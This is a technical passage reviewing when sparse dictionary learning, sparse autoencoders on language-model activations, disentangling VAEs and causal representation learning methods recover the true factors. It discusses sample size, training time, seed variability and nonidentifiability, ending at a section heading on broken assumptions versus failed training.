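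Random data do not contain such coincidences, because when the weights are random, four points lie in the same three-dimensional subspace only if they use the same three atoms. Hillar and Sommer prove that four random points per combination, or 2,240 in total, are then enough for any given dictionary. If the combinations are random too, some come up more often than others, so Hillar and Sommer's bound for a 95% chance of uniqueness rises to 44,800 points, just under the 50,000 in the experiment.

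Even that number is higher than necessary, because their calculation treats all ways of dividing the points among the combinations as equally likely, while independent draws divide them more evenly. A direct calculation shows that about 9,000 draws give every combination at least four points with 95% probability.

For larger dictionaries, no dataset could cover every combination of active atoms. With 3,200 atoms and exactly 20 active, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test of about this size. Each atom appears in many combinations, and a small share of them can be enough to determine its direction.

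*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that recovering a complete dictionary does not require points from every combination of atoms. Its argument about sparse rows, described earlier, depends instead on how often the atoms are active.

### Seeing every atom at least once

No method can learn an atom that never appears in the data. Suppose each of m atoms is active in a data point with probability θ. The probability that a given atom is missing from all p points is (1 − θ)ᵖ, which is close to e^(−θp) when θ is small. The expected number of missing atoms is therefore m · e^(−θp), which falls to 1 at

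p = (1/θ) log m.

In the equal-frequency version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, θ is 0.00625 and m is 3,200, so this takes only about 1,300 data points. In the unequal version, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^(−5.5) and 10^(−1.2). A feature at the bottom of that range appears about once in 316,000 points. On average, a sample of 100,000 points would contain no examples of about 280 of the 3,200 features, and a sample of a million would miss about three.

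One example is rarely enough to learn a feature from, because about 20 other features are active in the same data point. Song and colleagues compared two TopK SAEs trained on activations from Pythia-160M over 500 million tokens of text. Latents matched between the two SAEs had an average similarity of 0.964 if they activated more than 26,700 times per million tokens. The average was 0.514 for those that activated at most 2.4 times per million, or about 50 to 1,200 times each in the whole training set.

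But rare features can also be poorly represented because an SAE has too few latents for all the features. Representing common features then lowers the loss more, and more data would not remove this bias. In a synthetic test, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that represented a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so the most common group got about 22 times as many as the rarest.

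### Enough data for an efficient algorithm

The dictionary can be hard to find even when the sample determines it. For complete dictionaries, Spielman and colleagues proved that their linear-programming method succeeds with a sample size on the order of n² log² n, and conjectured that n log n would be enough. The table gives the counts for 100 atoms with about 5 active at a time. The last two rows leave out unknown constants.

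| What the data must provide | Formula | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| every atom at least once, on average all but one | (1/θ) log n | 92 |
| k + 1 points from every combination | (k + 1) · C(n, k) | 452 million |
| uniqueness by the row argument | n log n | 461 |
| success of the linear-programming method | n² log² n | 212,000 |

At θ = 1/n, the lowest activity rate the uniqueness theorem allows, the first and third formulas are the same. Apart from constants, the only obstacle to uniqueness is then the need to see every atom.

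The guarantee of Sun and colleagues covers much denser codes but requires far more data. At a fixed activity rate, the sample size in their landscape theorem grows roughly as n^5.5 for orthogonal dictionaries and n^9 for other complete ones. For the latter, it also grows as the eighth power of the condition number, so the theorem requires 100 million times as much data for a dictionary that stretches one direction ten times as much as another than for one that stretches all directions equally. These requirements come from the proof, and nobody has shown that the method needs nearly this much data.

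For overcomplete dictionaries, *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) lists an efficient algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues. Its guarantee uses a sample size on the order of m² log m for m atoms, or about 83 million for 3,200 atoms if constants are ignored. The guarantee also allows at most about n^(1/9) active atoms in n dimensions, again ignoring constants, which is fewer than two in 100 dimensions.

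### How noise and sampling move the minimum

Gribonval and colleagues also worked out where the minimum near the true dictionary lies when the data are noisy. They study the L1-penalised reconstruction loss with unit-length atoms. They assume that the k active atoms are chosen at random and that their weights have uncorrelated signs, which rules out the always-positive weights that favoured a wrong dictionary in the earlier two-atom example.

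Let r be the distance from the true dictionary, measured over all atoms together. For a suitable range of r, the expected loss at that distance exceeds the loss at the truth by at least a positive constant times

r(r − r₀),

where r₀ is proportional to the penalty weight λ. The r² term comes from worse reconstruction. The other term comes from the penalty, which a small tilt of the atoms can reduce. Once r is larger than r₀, the loss is higher than at the truth in every direction, so there must be a local minimum somewhere inside that distance. It need not be at the truth itself.

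Noise makes this worse because the proof needs the penalty λ to be large enough to stop the codes from using extra atoms to fit the noise, and a larger penalty increases r₀. Without noise, λ can be arbitrarily small, so the minimum can be arbitrarily close to the truth. Orthogonal dictionaries are an exception because their r₀ is zero, so with unlimited data the minimum is exactly at the truth, even with moderate noise.

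A finite sample adds error. Without noise, a sample on the order of n·m³ guarantees, with high probability, a minimum arbitrarily close to the true dictionary. With noise, the sample size required for an orthogonal dictionary grows as 1/r², where r is the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For other dictionaries with noisy data, the guarantee stops improving at a distance set by the penalty. More data would not remove that remaining error, so it falls under the second of the five questions, about the loss.

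Sun and colleagues' smoothed loss has a similar sampling error even when the data has no noise. Their bound on the distance between a minimum and the nearest atom of an orthogonal dictionary shrinks as √(log p / p) with p samples, so halving the bound also takes roughly four times the data.

Gribonval and colleagues' conditions are too strict for most SAE experiments. They limit cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others, to 1/4. With 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair overlaps by at least 0.258, which is already above the limit. Even for a dictionary of two orthogonal bases that overlap as little as possible, with one atom active at a time, the theorem applies only in more than 20,000 dimensions. It also proves only that a good local minimum exists, not that gradient descent from a random start will reach it.

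### Agreement that rises after the loss is flat

The best evidence about training time comes from SAEs trained for many epochs, or passes through the same data. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73.

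Liu's measure averages each atom's similarity to its nearest atom in the other run. Unlike the MCC, it does not require a one-to-one matching. The final score was 2.44 times that of random dictionaries, which must therefore have scored about 0.30.

Liu found the same delay in SAEs trained on three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For the largest model, the SAEs had between 1.3 and 10 times as many latents as the activations' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use. After shorter training, stability had seemed to depend on a threshold in this ratio. With enough training the threshold disappeared, and all the SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random score.

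Those multiples are higher than 2.44 but probably mean less agreement, because the random baseline is lower. This model's activations have 1,024 dimensions, and with a few thousand random atoms in that many dimensions, the nearest match scores only about 0.11. A score 4.5 times as high would be about 0.5.

The similarity score can also peak before the dictionaries have settled. When Liu reset dead latents during training, similarity rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, higher than the eventual 0.73, then fell below the level of runs without resets. Anyone who stopped at epoch 10 would have reported the best agreement in the experiment.

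*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training made the decoders more similar, but similarity in when the latents activate and what they do lagged behind, so similar decoder atoms alone do not show that two SAEs match. In Song and colleagues' runs on Pythia-160M, agreement between seeds rose steadily during training for all seven SAE designs, and for BatchTopK it was still rising after 250,000 steps.

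Longer training helps only if the loss leads towards the right dictionary. In the small L1 experiment described earlier, it eventually made recovery worse.

### Why the loss curve flattens first

A loss can be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Suppose it is

½(u² + 0.001v²),

so that the solution is u = v = 0. Start at u = v = 1 with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies u by 0.9 and v by 0.9999. After 100 steps, the loss has fallen by 99.9%, from 0.5005 to about 0.0005, but v is still 0.99. It takes about 6,800 more steps for v to reach 0.5, and on an ordinary plot the loss curve looks flat throughout.

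The slow progress would be visible on a logarithmic plot, because the lowest possible loss in this example is zero. A real SAE has some reconstruction error that training can't remove, and nobody knows exactly how much. That error and the random variation between batches can together hide the small improvements that remain.

Rare features create nearly flat directions of this kind. In Korznikov and colleagues' unequal-frequency test, about 35% of the features have a probability below 1 in 10,000, and together these features account for only about 0.15% of all feature activity. A run could miss all of them and have almost the same reconstruction error as a run that learned them. Common features can have the same problem when they interfere strongly, as the comparison with random directions in the previous section showed.

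### What more data changes in language-model SAEs

SAEs for language models usually see each activation once, so a larger dataset normally means longer training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They tested four SAE designs on three language models.

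SAEs needed little training data to reconstruct activations well. One score measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. For one ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, this score was 0.993 with 5 million training tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. Other measures, such as how well a language model could describe individual latents, did not improve consistently with more data.

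The features themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues matched each SAE to the reference twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent has a consistent counterpart if both matchings pair it with the same reference latent. It is a strict match if, in addition, both similarities are above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, consistent counterpart | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, consistent counterpart | ReLU, strict match |
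|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A consistent counterpart can still have a different meaning. In one medium-similarity pair, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a high-similarity pair, both latents responded to comparatives, often followed by "than".

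The counterpart figures may be high partly because the runs started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents if the starting weights had differed. The study therefore probably measures how much the amount of data changes the result from a given start, rather than how well different seeds agree. It also does not compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how close to 100% the strict matches could get.

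Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random fraction of them ends up with the same features as one trained on all of them. But the proof assumes that training approaches the best solution for its sample, and that all the best solutions for unlimited data have the same features. The second assumption is doubtful for some of these SAEs. The ReLU SAE that scored 0.995 used an average of about 1,290 latents per token in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The spark condition cannot hold with more than 1,152 active latents, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to this SAE.

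Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random. Latents were then easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. With 5 million tokens, the chosen activations were on average 29% longer than those in the full dataset. A sample like this changes the loss that training minimises, so the theorem about random fractions no longer applies.

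It is also hard to tell whether the gains in the table come from more data or more training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000, so the two statements cannot both be true. If each activation was used once, the smaller runs were also much shorter, and Liu's results suggest that this alone could explain much of the difference. Training on the same 5 million activations for 244,000 steps would separate the two explanations.

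## Disentanglement models trained from many random seeds

More data and longer training cannot distinguish between solutions that fit the data equally well. Disentanglement research encountered this problem on a large scale. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's colour, position or size. Researchers usually test for this by training a model on rendered images alone, because whoever renders an image sets its factors and so knows their true values.

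### Training a variational autoencoder

Most models in this literature are variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each image x, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent, a mean μ and a noise level σ. Training then draws the latent's value as z = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these noisy values. With squared error, the loss for one image is

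‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

The second term measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior, which is a standard normal distribution for every latent. The term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the latent is then pure noise and carries no information about the image. A useful latent needs a smaller σ, which the term penalizes because −log σ² grows as σ shrinks. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a higher β. After training, researchers drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

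### More than 12,000 runs

The best-known test of these models is now several years old. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared six methods:

- β-VAE.
- AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets the latents carry more information during training.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise statistical dependence between latents.
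- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, which push the latents' overall distribution towards one with independent coordinates.

Each method ran at six regularisation strengths on seven data sets, with 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture, optimiser, batch size and number of latents (ten). Six scores measured how well each model separated the true factors.

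The methods' scores overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores within a data set, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, so the standard deviation between seeds at a single setting was about 64% of the standard deviation across all runs on the same data set. A run with a good seed and a poor regularisation strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good regularisation strength.

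Locatello and colleagues conclude that the seed and the regularisation strength matter more than the method. On these averages, the seed alone matters more than the method, as do the seed and strength together, but strength adds only 22 percentage points to what the method explains. All these shares also depend on which six strengths they tested. The extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reaches the same main conclusions.

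Later studies measured how much scores vary across seeds within a single setting. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI disentanglement scores between 0.157 and 0.471 for the β-VAE on dSprites, a data set of simple two-dimensional shapes. DCI disentanglement runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each latent helps to predict only one factor. FactorVAE was much steadier on Shapes3D, a data set of coloured objects in a room, with a standard deviation of 0.031. But Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, measured a standard deviation of 0.18 for FactorVAE on the same data using a different score, so a method that looks stable in one study may not look stable in another.

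### Picking the good runs without labels

Variation between seeds would matter less if researchers could train many models and keep the best. But computing any of the six scores requires the true factors, and a researcher who had those would have little need for unsupervised learning. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked whether quantities computed without labels could be used instead. They tried the reconstruction error, the distance from the prior, the evidence lower bound (which an ordinary VAE maximises) and an estimate of the dependence between latents. Some of these correlated with some scores on some data sets, but they found no consistent pattern.

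They also tried using labels to choose a training setting and then reusing it elsewhere. For one seed, one score and one data set, they picked the best combination of method and strength, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same score and data set, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and when the score also changed, it fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance. Even a well-chosen setting gives good results with some seeds and bad results with others, and the researcher has no way to tell which are which.

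Unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), a later method by Duan and colleagues, favours models whose latents match those of models trained from other seeds, on the assumption that disentangled runs resemble one another while entangled runs each mix the factors differently. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) used UDR to set the strength of a sparsity constraint and found the choice reasonable, though not always the best.

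*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) found that UDR usually rose and fell with the average MCC between pairs of seeds. This is weaker support because both measure agreement between runs, and runs can agree on a wrong solution.

### Why the images cannot determine the axes

Locatello and colleagues also proved that the general problem has no unique solution. Suppose an image depends on two independent factors, colour z₁ and position z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors by rotating them 45 degrees:

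u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The rotated coordinates u are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation and then draws the image produces exactly the same distribution of images from u as the original decoder produces from z, but changing only the colour now changes both coordinates. Nobody can tell from the images, however many there are, which pair of coordinates is the true one, and the same is true for any other angle of rotation.

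The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. For any such set, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution unchanged. If the factors are uniformly distributed, for example, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate the result, and convert each new coordinate back to a uniform distribution. The decoder can be any function, so it can undo such a transformation.

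Two seeds can therefore both reach the best possible fit and still return different factors. Their disagreement alone does not show that gradient descent failed, though it would for complete dictionaries. The failure belongs under the first of the five questions because the solution is not unique without further assumptions about the factors or the decoder.

Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make disentanglement hopeless in practice. Real data have structure, and a model may happen to favour the right axes. This must happen to some extent, because the β-VAE does much better than chance. In the experiments of Zietlow and colleagues, its average mutual information gap (MIG) on Shapes3D was 0.60, compared with 0.06 for a plain autoencoder. The MIG is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does.

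### How independent noise favours certain axes

One explanation involves the noise in the encoder. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, point out that with the standard prior, rotating the latents leaves the β-VAE's objective unchanged. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, observe that this holds only if the noise can rotate with them. In practice, the encoder adds independent noise to each latent, probably for computational convenience, so some rotations give a lower loss than others.

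Suppose one unit of the colour latent changes the image by 3 and one unit of the position latent changes it by 1, in directions at right angles. The noise then adds

9σ₁² + σ₂²

to the squared error. For small σ, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through −log σ₁² − log σ₂², so a fixed penalty means a fixed product σ₁σ₂. If that product is 0.01, the best choice is σ₁² = 0.0033 and σ₂² = 0.03, which adds 0.06 to the error. The colour latent has less noise because its errors do more damage.

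If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, each one affects the image equally, and the noise adds 5σ₁² + 5σ₂² to the reconstruction error. For the same product σ₁σ₂, the lowest value of this sum is 0.10. The rotated code carries the same information at the same penalty, but its reconstructions are worse, so the loss is lower with the original axes.

These axes are the directions along which the image varies most and least, as in principal component analysis (PCA). For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of the result. They hold the rest of the model fixed and minimise a logarithmic version of the noise's contribution to the error. At every minimum, small changes in different latents move the image in perpendicular directions. This simplified problem has no spurious minima, although the full VAE loss might.

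One test of the explanation used a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise, which restores the freedom to rotate. On dSprites, this model scored 0.12 ± 0.06 for disentanglement, close to the plain autoencoder's 0.09 ± 0.04 and well below the ordinary β-VAE's 0.33 ± 0.15. On synthetic data generated from two factors by a linear map, the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.99 ± 0.01 and the version with correlated noise scored 0.71 ± 0.31. Among repeated runs of the ordinary β-VAE on dSprites, those with more nearly perpendicular decoder directions scored higher.

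The mechanism cannot favour one rotation if colour and position affect the image equally strongly. Every rotation in the example would then have the same loss, and the seed could determine which one a run ends in. Even when the loss strongly favours one rotation, the directions of greatest variation may not be the factors a person would name.

### Small changes to the images

Zietlow and colleagues tested how far success depends on this match between the factors and the directions of variation. They trained several β-VAEs on the same images and selected the most and the least disentangled. They then trained another network to alter each image slightly, without changing its true factors, so that the entangled model's code became easier to decode and the disentangled model's code became harder to decode. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size to the images.

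The table gives the mean and standard deviation of MIG scores on Shapes3D over ten seeds. SlowVAE and PCL both learn from the order of images in time, but PCL trains a classifier rather than a VAE.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Images with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| PCL | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

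The targeted changes almost eliminated disentanglement in the β-VAE, while random noise did not reduce it. The difference was smaller on dSprites, where the β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the targeted changes and to 0.14 with random noise.

Zietlow and colleagues suggest that good and bad seeds end in competing minima of the loss. This fits the wide spread on the original images, but it does not show whether the bad seeds reached an equally good minimum or got stuck in a worse one. Comparing the final losses of good and bad seeds at the same setting would help answer this. The inconsistent correlations that Locatello and colleagues found suggest that a lower loss is not a reliable sign of disentanglement, although their comparison also covered different methods and strengths. It is also unclear why random noise reduced the β-VAE's spread from 0.31 to 0.05.

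### Models with a uniqueness theorem

Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues list several kinds, including auxiliary information about each data point, structure over time, and sparse dependencies between factors.

Clapham et al. (2026) explain in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* that identifiable VAEs (iVAEs) replace the fixed prior with one that depends on auxiliary information in the form of a known label, such as the image's class. The paper describes the result as unique up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can still mix the factors, so disentanglement requires stronger conditions.

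To see what those conditions can look like, suppose the images in the earlier example come in two labelled groups. Position has variance 1 in both groups, while colour has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second group, so a model that requires independent latents in both groups rules out the rotation. If both variances were 4 in the second group, the covariance would be zero and the rotation would still fit.

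*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that factors that change continuously under random disturbances are unique up to order, scale and a constant shift, given data from two regimes with the same underlying dynamics but different amounts of noise. This holds even if sensors record only an unknown smooth, invertible function of the factors. It requires that no two factors have the same ratio of noise variances between the two regimes.

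Experiments on synthetic systems match the theorem's predictions about when the factors are identifiable. The paper also applies the method to monitoring data from the Hardanger Bridge in Norway, where nobody knows the true factors. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the true factors. The training loss only approximates the likelihood, because nothing forces the learned encoder to be invertible.

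Synthetic data also let researchers tell whether a model has missed the true factors or mixed them together. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) trains a VAE on such data, assuming that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions. Across five seeds, most of the competing methods had a low mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Their latents still contained the factors, since a linear function of them predicted the true factors well, but the factors were mixed. Penalising dense dependencies raised the MCC, and the gain was larger when the data met the theorem's assumptions.

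SlowVAE is the clearest example of a model that has a uniqueness theorem but does not reliably recover the true factors. The theorem relies on the prior's assumption that factors usually change little from one moment to the next and occasionally change a lot. SlowVAE's scores on the original Shapes3D images still had a standard deviation of 0.19 across seeds, and its average score fell from 0.53 on those images to 0.13 on the altered ones.

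Those alterations did not change the factors or their order in time, and PCL performed about as well as before, so the necessary information was still in the images. If the theorem applied to the original images, it should also apply to the altered ones, as long as different factors still produced different images. A lack of uniqueness is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. On the altered images, an entangled code may have had a lower SlowVAE loss than a disentangled one (the second question), or descent may have missed a better solution (the third).

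Nelson and colleagues instead restrict the decoder and correct the rotation after training. If the decoder nearly preserves distances, it cannot compensate for the stretching and squeezing in the uniform example, and the main ambiguity left is a rotation. Independent component analysis can then find the right rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. On four image data sets, this step raised a plain autoencoder's average modularity (how far each latent follows only one factor) from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. But they used the true factors to choose every method's hyperparameters, so these scores show what each method can achieve when labels are available for tuning.

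The step also reduced disagreement between pairs of networks trained independently on the same data. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, it removed nearly 60% of the disagreement that the best possible rotation could remove. For two Pythia-160M language models, it removed 25%.

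## Causal representation learning on an optical experiment

Tests of recovery usually rely on simulated data, because the researcher has to know the true factors. *CausalVerse* (2025), for example, is a benchmark of realistic simulated scenes with known causes. A physical device can serve the same purpose if the experimenter controls its inputs. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses an optical experiment to test three methods that have uniqueness theorems. None consistently recovered the inputs.

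The three methods belong to causal representation learning, which searches for hidden variables that may influence one another, and often for the links between them. As the previous section explained, images alone cannot determine such variables, so each method needs extra information. One uses interventions, another several simultaneous measurements, and the third a record of interventions over time.

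### Five known causes

A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs sits at one end of the light tunnel. Its light passes through two rotating polarisers and reaches a camera. The five causes are the brightness of the three colours and the angles of the two polarisers. The data are the camera's images and the readings of sensors along the tunnel. A computer sets the inputs, so Gamella and colleagues know the true causes of every image.

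The physics is simple. Outside the overexposed centre of the image, pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp's brightness. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles and β is a constant for the light that gets through even when the polarisers are crossed. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so turning both polarisers by 10 degrees would not change it. The individual angles show up in a halo at the edge of the image, where light reflects off the polarisers' frames.

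Different inputs therefore give different images, as the theorems require. To check that a network can recover the causes from the images, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled examples and tested it on 500 new ones. Its predictions explained 97.6% of the variance in the causes (R² = 0.976) on the data for the first two methods and 91.4% on the data for the third.

But the real device breaks the common assumption that the causes determine the image exactly. The lamp flickers about 2,000 times a second and the sensor readings have small errors, so the same inputs can give slightly different images. The polarisers' angles affect the relative strength of these two kinds of noise at the camera, so the noise is not simply a fixed amount added to a clean image.

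To see how much this matters, Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator. It computes sensor readings with physical formulas and generates images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 photographs. They then ran each method on real and simulated data. The comparison tests only the mapping from causes to data. It can't show whether a method's assumptions about the links between causes are realistic, because a program generated the inputs to satisfy those assumptions.

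### The contrastive method

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues proved the theorem behind the first method in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023). They assume that each cause is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and that a smooth one-to-one function turns the causes into images. The learner has images of the system when it is undisturbed and under interventions that each change one cause. Every cause must be the target of at least one intervention, but the learner need not know which intervention targets which cause.

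If each intervention also cuts its target off from the target's own causes, the hidden causes and their links are unique up to order and scale. Without that condition, the theorem guarantees the causes only up to an invertible linear map, which can mix them. Training is contrastive, meaning a network learns to tell images from each intervention apart from images of the undisturbed system.

Gamella and colleagues collected 10,000 images of the undisturbed tunnel and 10,000 for each of five interventions. They trained from five random starts:

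| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| MCC with the true causes | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 0.891 ± 0.005 |
| Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |

A latent with a correlation of 0.285 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its cause. The scoring gives the learned graph as many links as the true one, so each missed link comes with a false one, and the pair counts as two errors. The method therefore missed an average of 3.8 links on the real images, but only one on the simulated images.

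Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mapping. They suggest that noise makes it hard to detect the interventions in the learned representation. The images must still contain enough information to recover the causes, since the supervised network predicted them almost perfectly from the same kind of images. Buchholz and colleagues extend their theorem to noise that is independent of the causes and added to the image, but the tunnel's noise does not have this form.

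The real and simulated images also differ in more than noise. The simulator smooths out some of the fine detail in the halo, the part of the image that distinguishes the individual angles. Real images could therefore be harder to learn from even without noise. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would separate the two explanations.

Another problem is that Gamella and colleagues describe the interventions as shifts in the target's mean. If the target otherwise still depends on its own causes, the stronger guarantee does not apply. Suppose red is a random number e₁, and green is red plus an independent random number e₂ with the same variance. An intervention on green adds a constant to e₂. A rival model could treat e₁ and e₂ as the causal variables, with no link between them, and compute green as their sum in the mapping to the image. It would produce the same images under every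 intervention.

The second cause in the rival solution has a correlation of 0.71 with green, so the solution's MCC with the truth is (1 + 0.71)/2 = 0.85. This kind of ambiguity could explain why even the simulated runs scored below 1. It cannot explain the much lower score on real images, because the simulated and real versions used the same kind of intervention.

### The multiview method

The second method compares several views, which are different measurements of the same situation. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, assume that each view is a smooth, invertible function of some of the causes. The causes can influence one another and can have almost any smooth distribution.

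The loss in their basic theorem has two parts. One rewards the encoders for giving the same output for different views of the same situation, so they have to discard anything that only one view shows. The other rewards outputs spread evenly over their range, so the encoders cannot discard what the views share. At the minimum, the outputs contain all the information about the shared causes and nothing else. If the views share several causes, the outputs may still mix them.

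In the tunnel, the camera image depends on all five causes. A second view combines the lamp's current with four light readings and depends only on the three colours. Each of the other two views is a sensor's measurement of one polariser's angle. The table gives R² scores from the hyperparameter search, averaged over three seeds, for a setting with the main experiment's batch size and learning rate.

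| Views compared | Shared causes | R² for the shared causes | R² for the other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and light readings | red, green, blue | 0.81, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.32 and 0.64 |
| Image and first angle sensor | first angle | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Image and second angle sensor | second angle | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.16 |

The method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles, the reverse of what the theorem's assumptions would suggest. Different colour settings can give similar light readings, so the light view is not fully invertible, whereas each angle sensor is an almost perfect linear measure of its angle.

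The scores for the other causes are hard to interpret because the causes are correlated. An encoder that kept only the colours would still predict the second angle to some extent. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score that avoids this problem by testing whether a latent still depends on a cause once the other causes are known.

Gamella and colleagues traced the failure on the angles to the image encoder, which did not learn them, although the angle sensors' encoders did. The reported scores average the two encoders, so a perfect sensor encoder and an image encoder no better than guessing the mean would give 0.5. The scores of 0.38 suggest that the image encoder did worse than guessing the mean, or that a sensor encoder failed in some runs.

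The image encoder could represent the angles, since the same network recovered them with an R² of 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it with labels. So there is a solution in which the image and sensor encoders agree almost perfectly, and unsupervised training did not find it. This suggests that the failure falls under the third of the five questions (whether descent reaches a global minimiser) or the fifth (whether training ran long enough). If the encoders agreed on the training images but not on new ones, it would fall under the fourth, about sample size.

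The second question, about the loss, also remains open. Gamella and colleagues used a version of the method with a different loss, Barlow Twins, as the original study did for images. They could have computed this loss for the encoders trained with labels and compared it with the loss that unsupervised training reached, but they do not report doing so.

### The time-series method

The third method is CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022. It assumes that each state of the system depends only on the previous one, that causes do not affect one another within a time step, and that the training data identify which cause each intervention changed. Its theory allows for noise in the observations. CITRIS assigns groups of latents to the causes, and ideally each group contains information about its own cause and no other.

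Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 time steps and used the first 80,000 for training. Red brightness and the first angle followed random walks, green moved towards red, and blue moved towards green. The second angle moved towards or away from the first, depending on whether blue was brighter than red. At 70% of the steps, an intervention set one randomly chosen cause to a random value.

On real images, the average R² between each group of latents and its own cause was 0.092 ± 0.056. The highest R² between a group and a wrong cause was 0.620 ± 0.091. The simulated images gave almost the same scores, 0.120 and 0.636. The latents therefore contained some information about the causes, but in the wrong groups.

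Noise is an unlikely explanation, since CITRIS allows for it and also failed when there was none. Training for 500 epochs instead of 250 did not improve the score, nor did matching the number of latents to the number of causes or fixing in advance which latents belonged to which cause. Gamella and colleagues suggest that one faulty component, such as an encoder that misses one cause, may disrupt the others, but they did not find the source of the failure.

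### Broken assumptions or failed training

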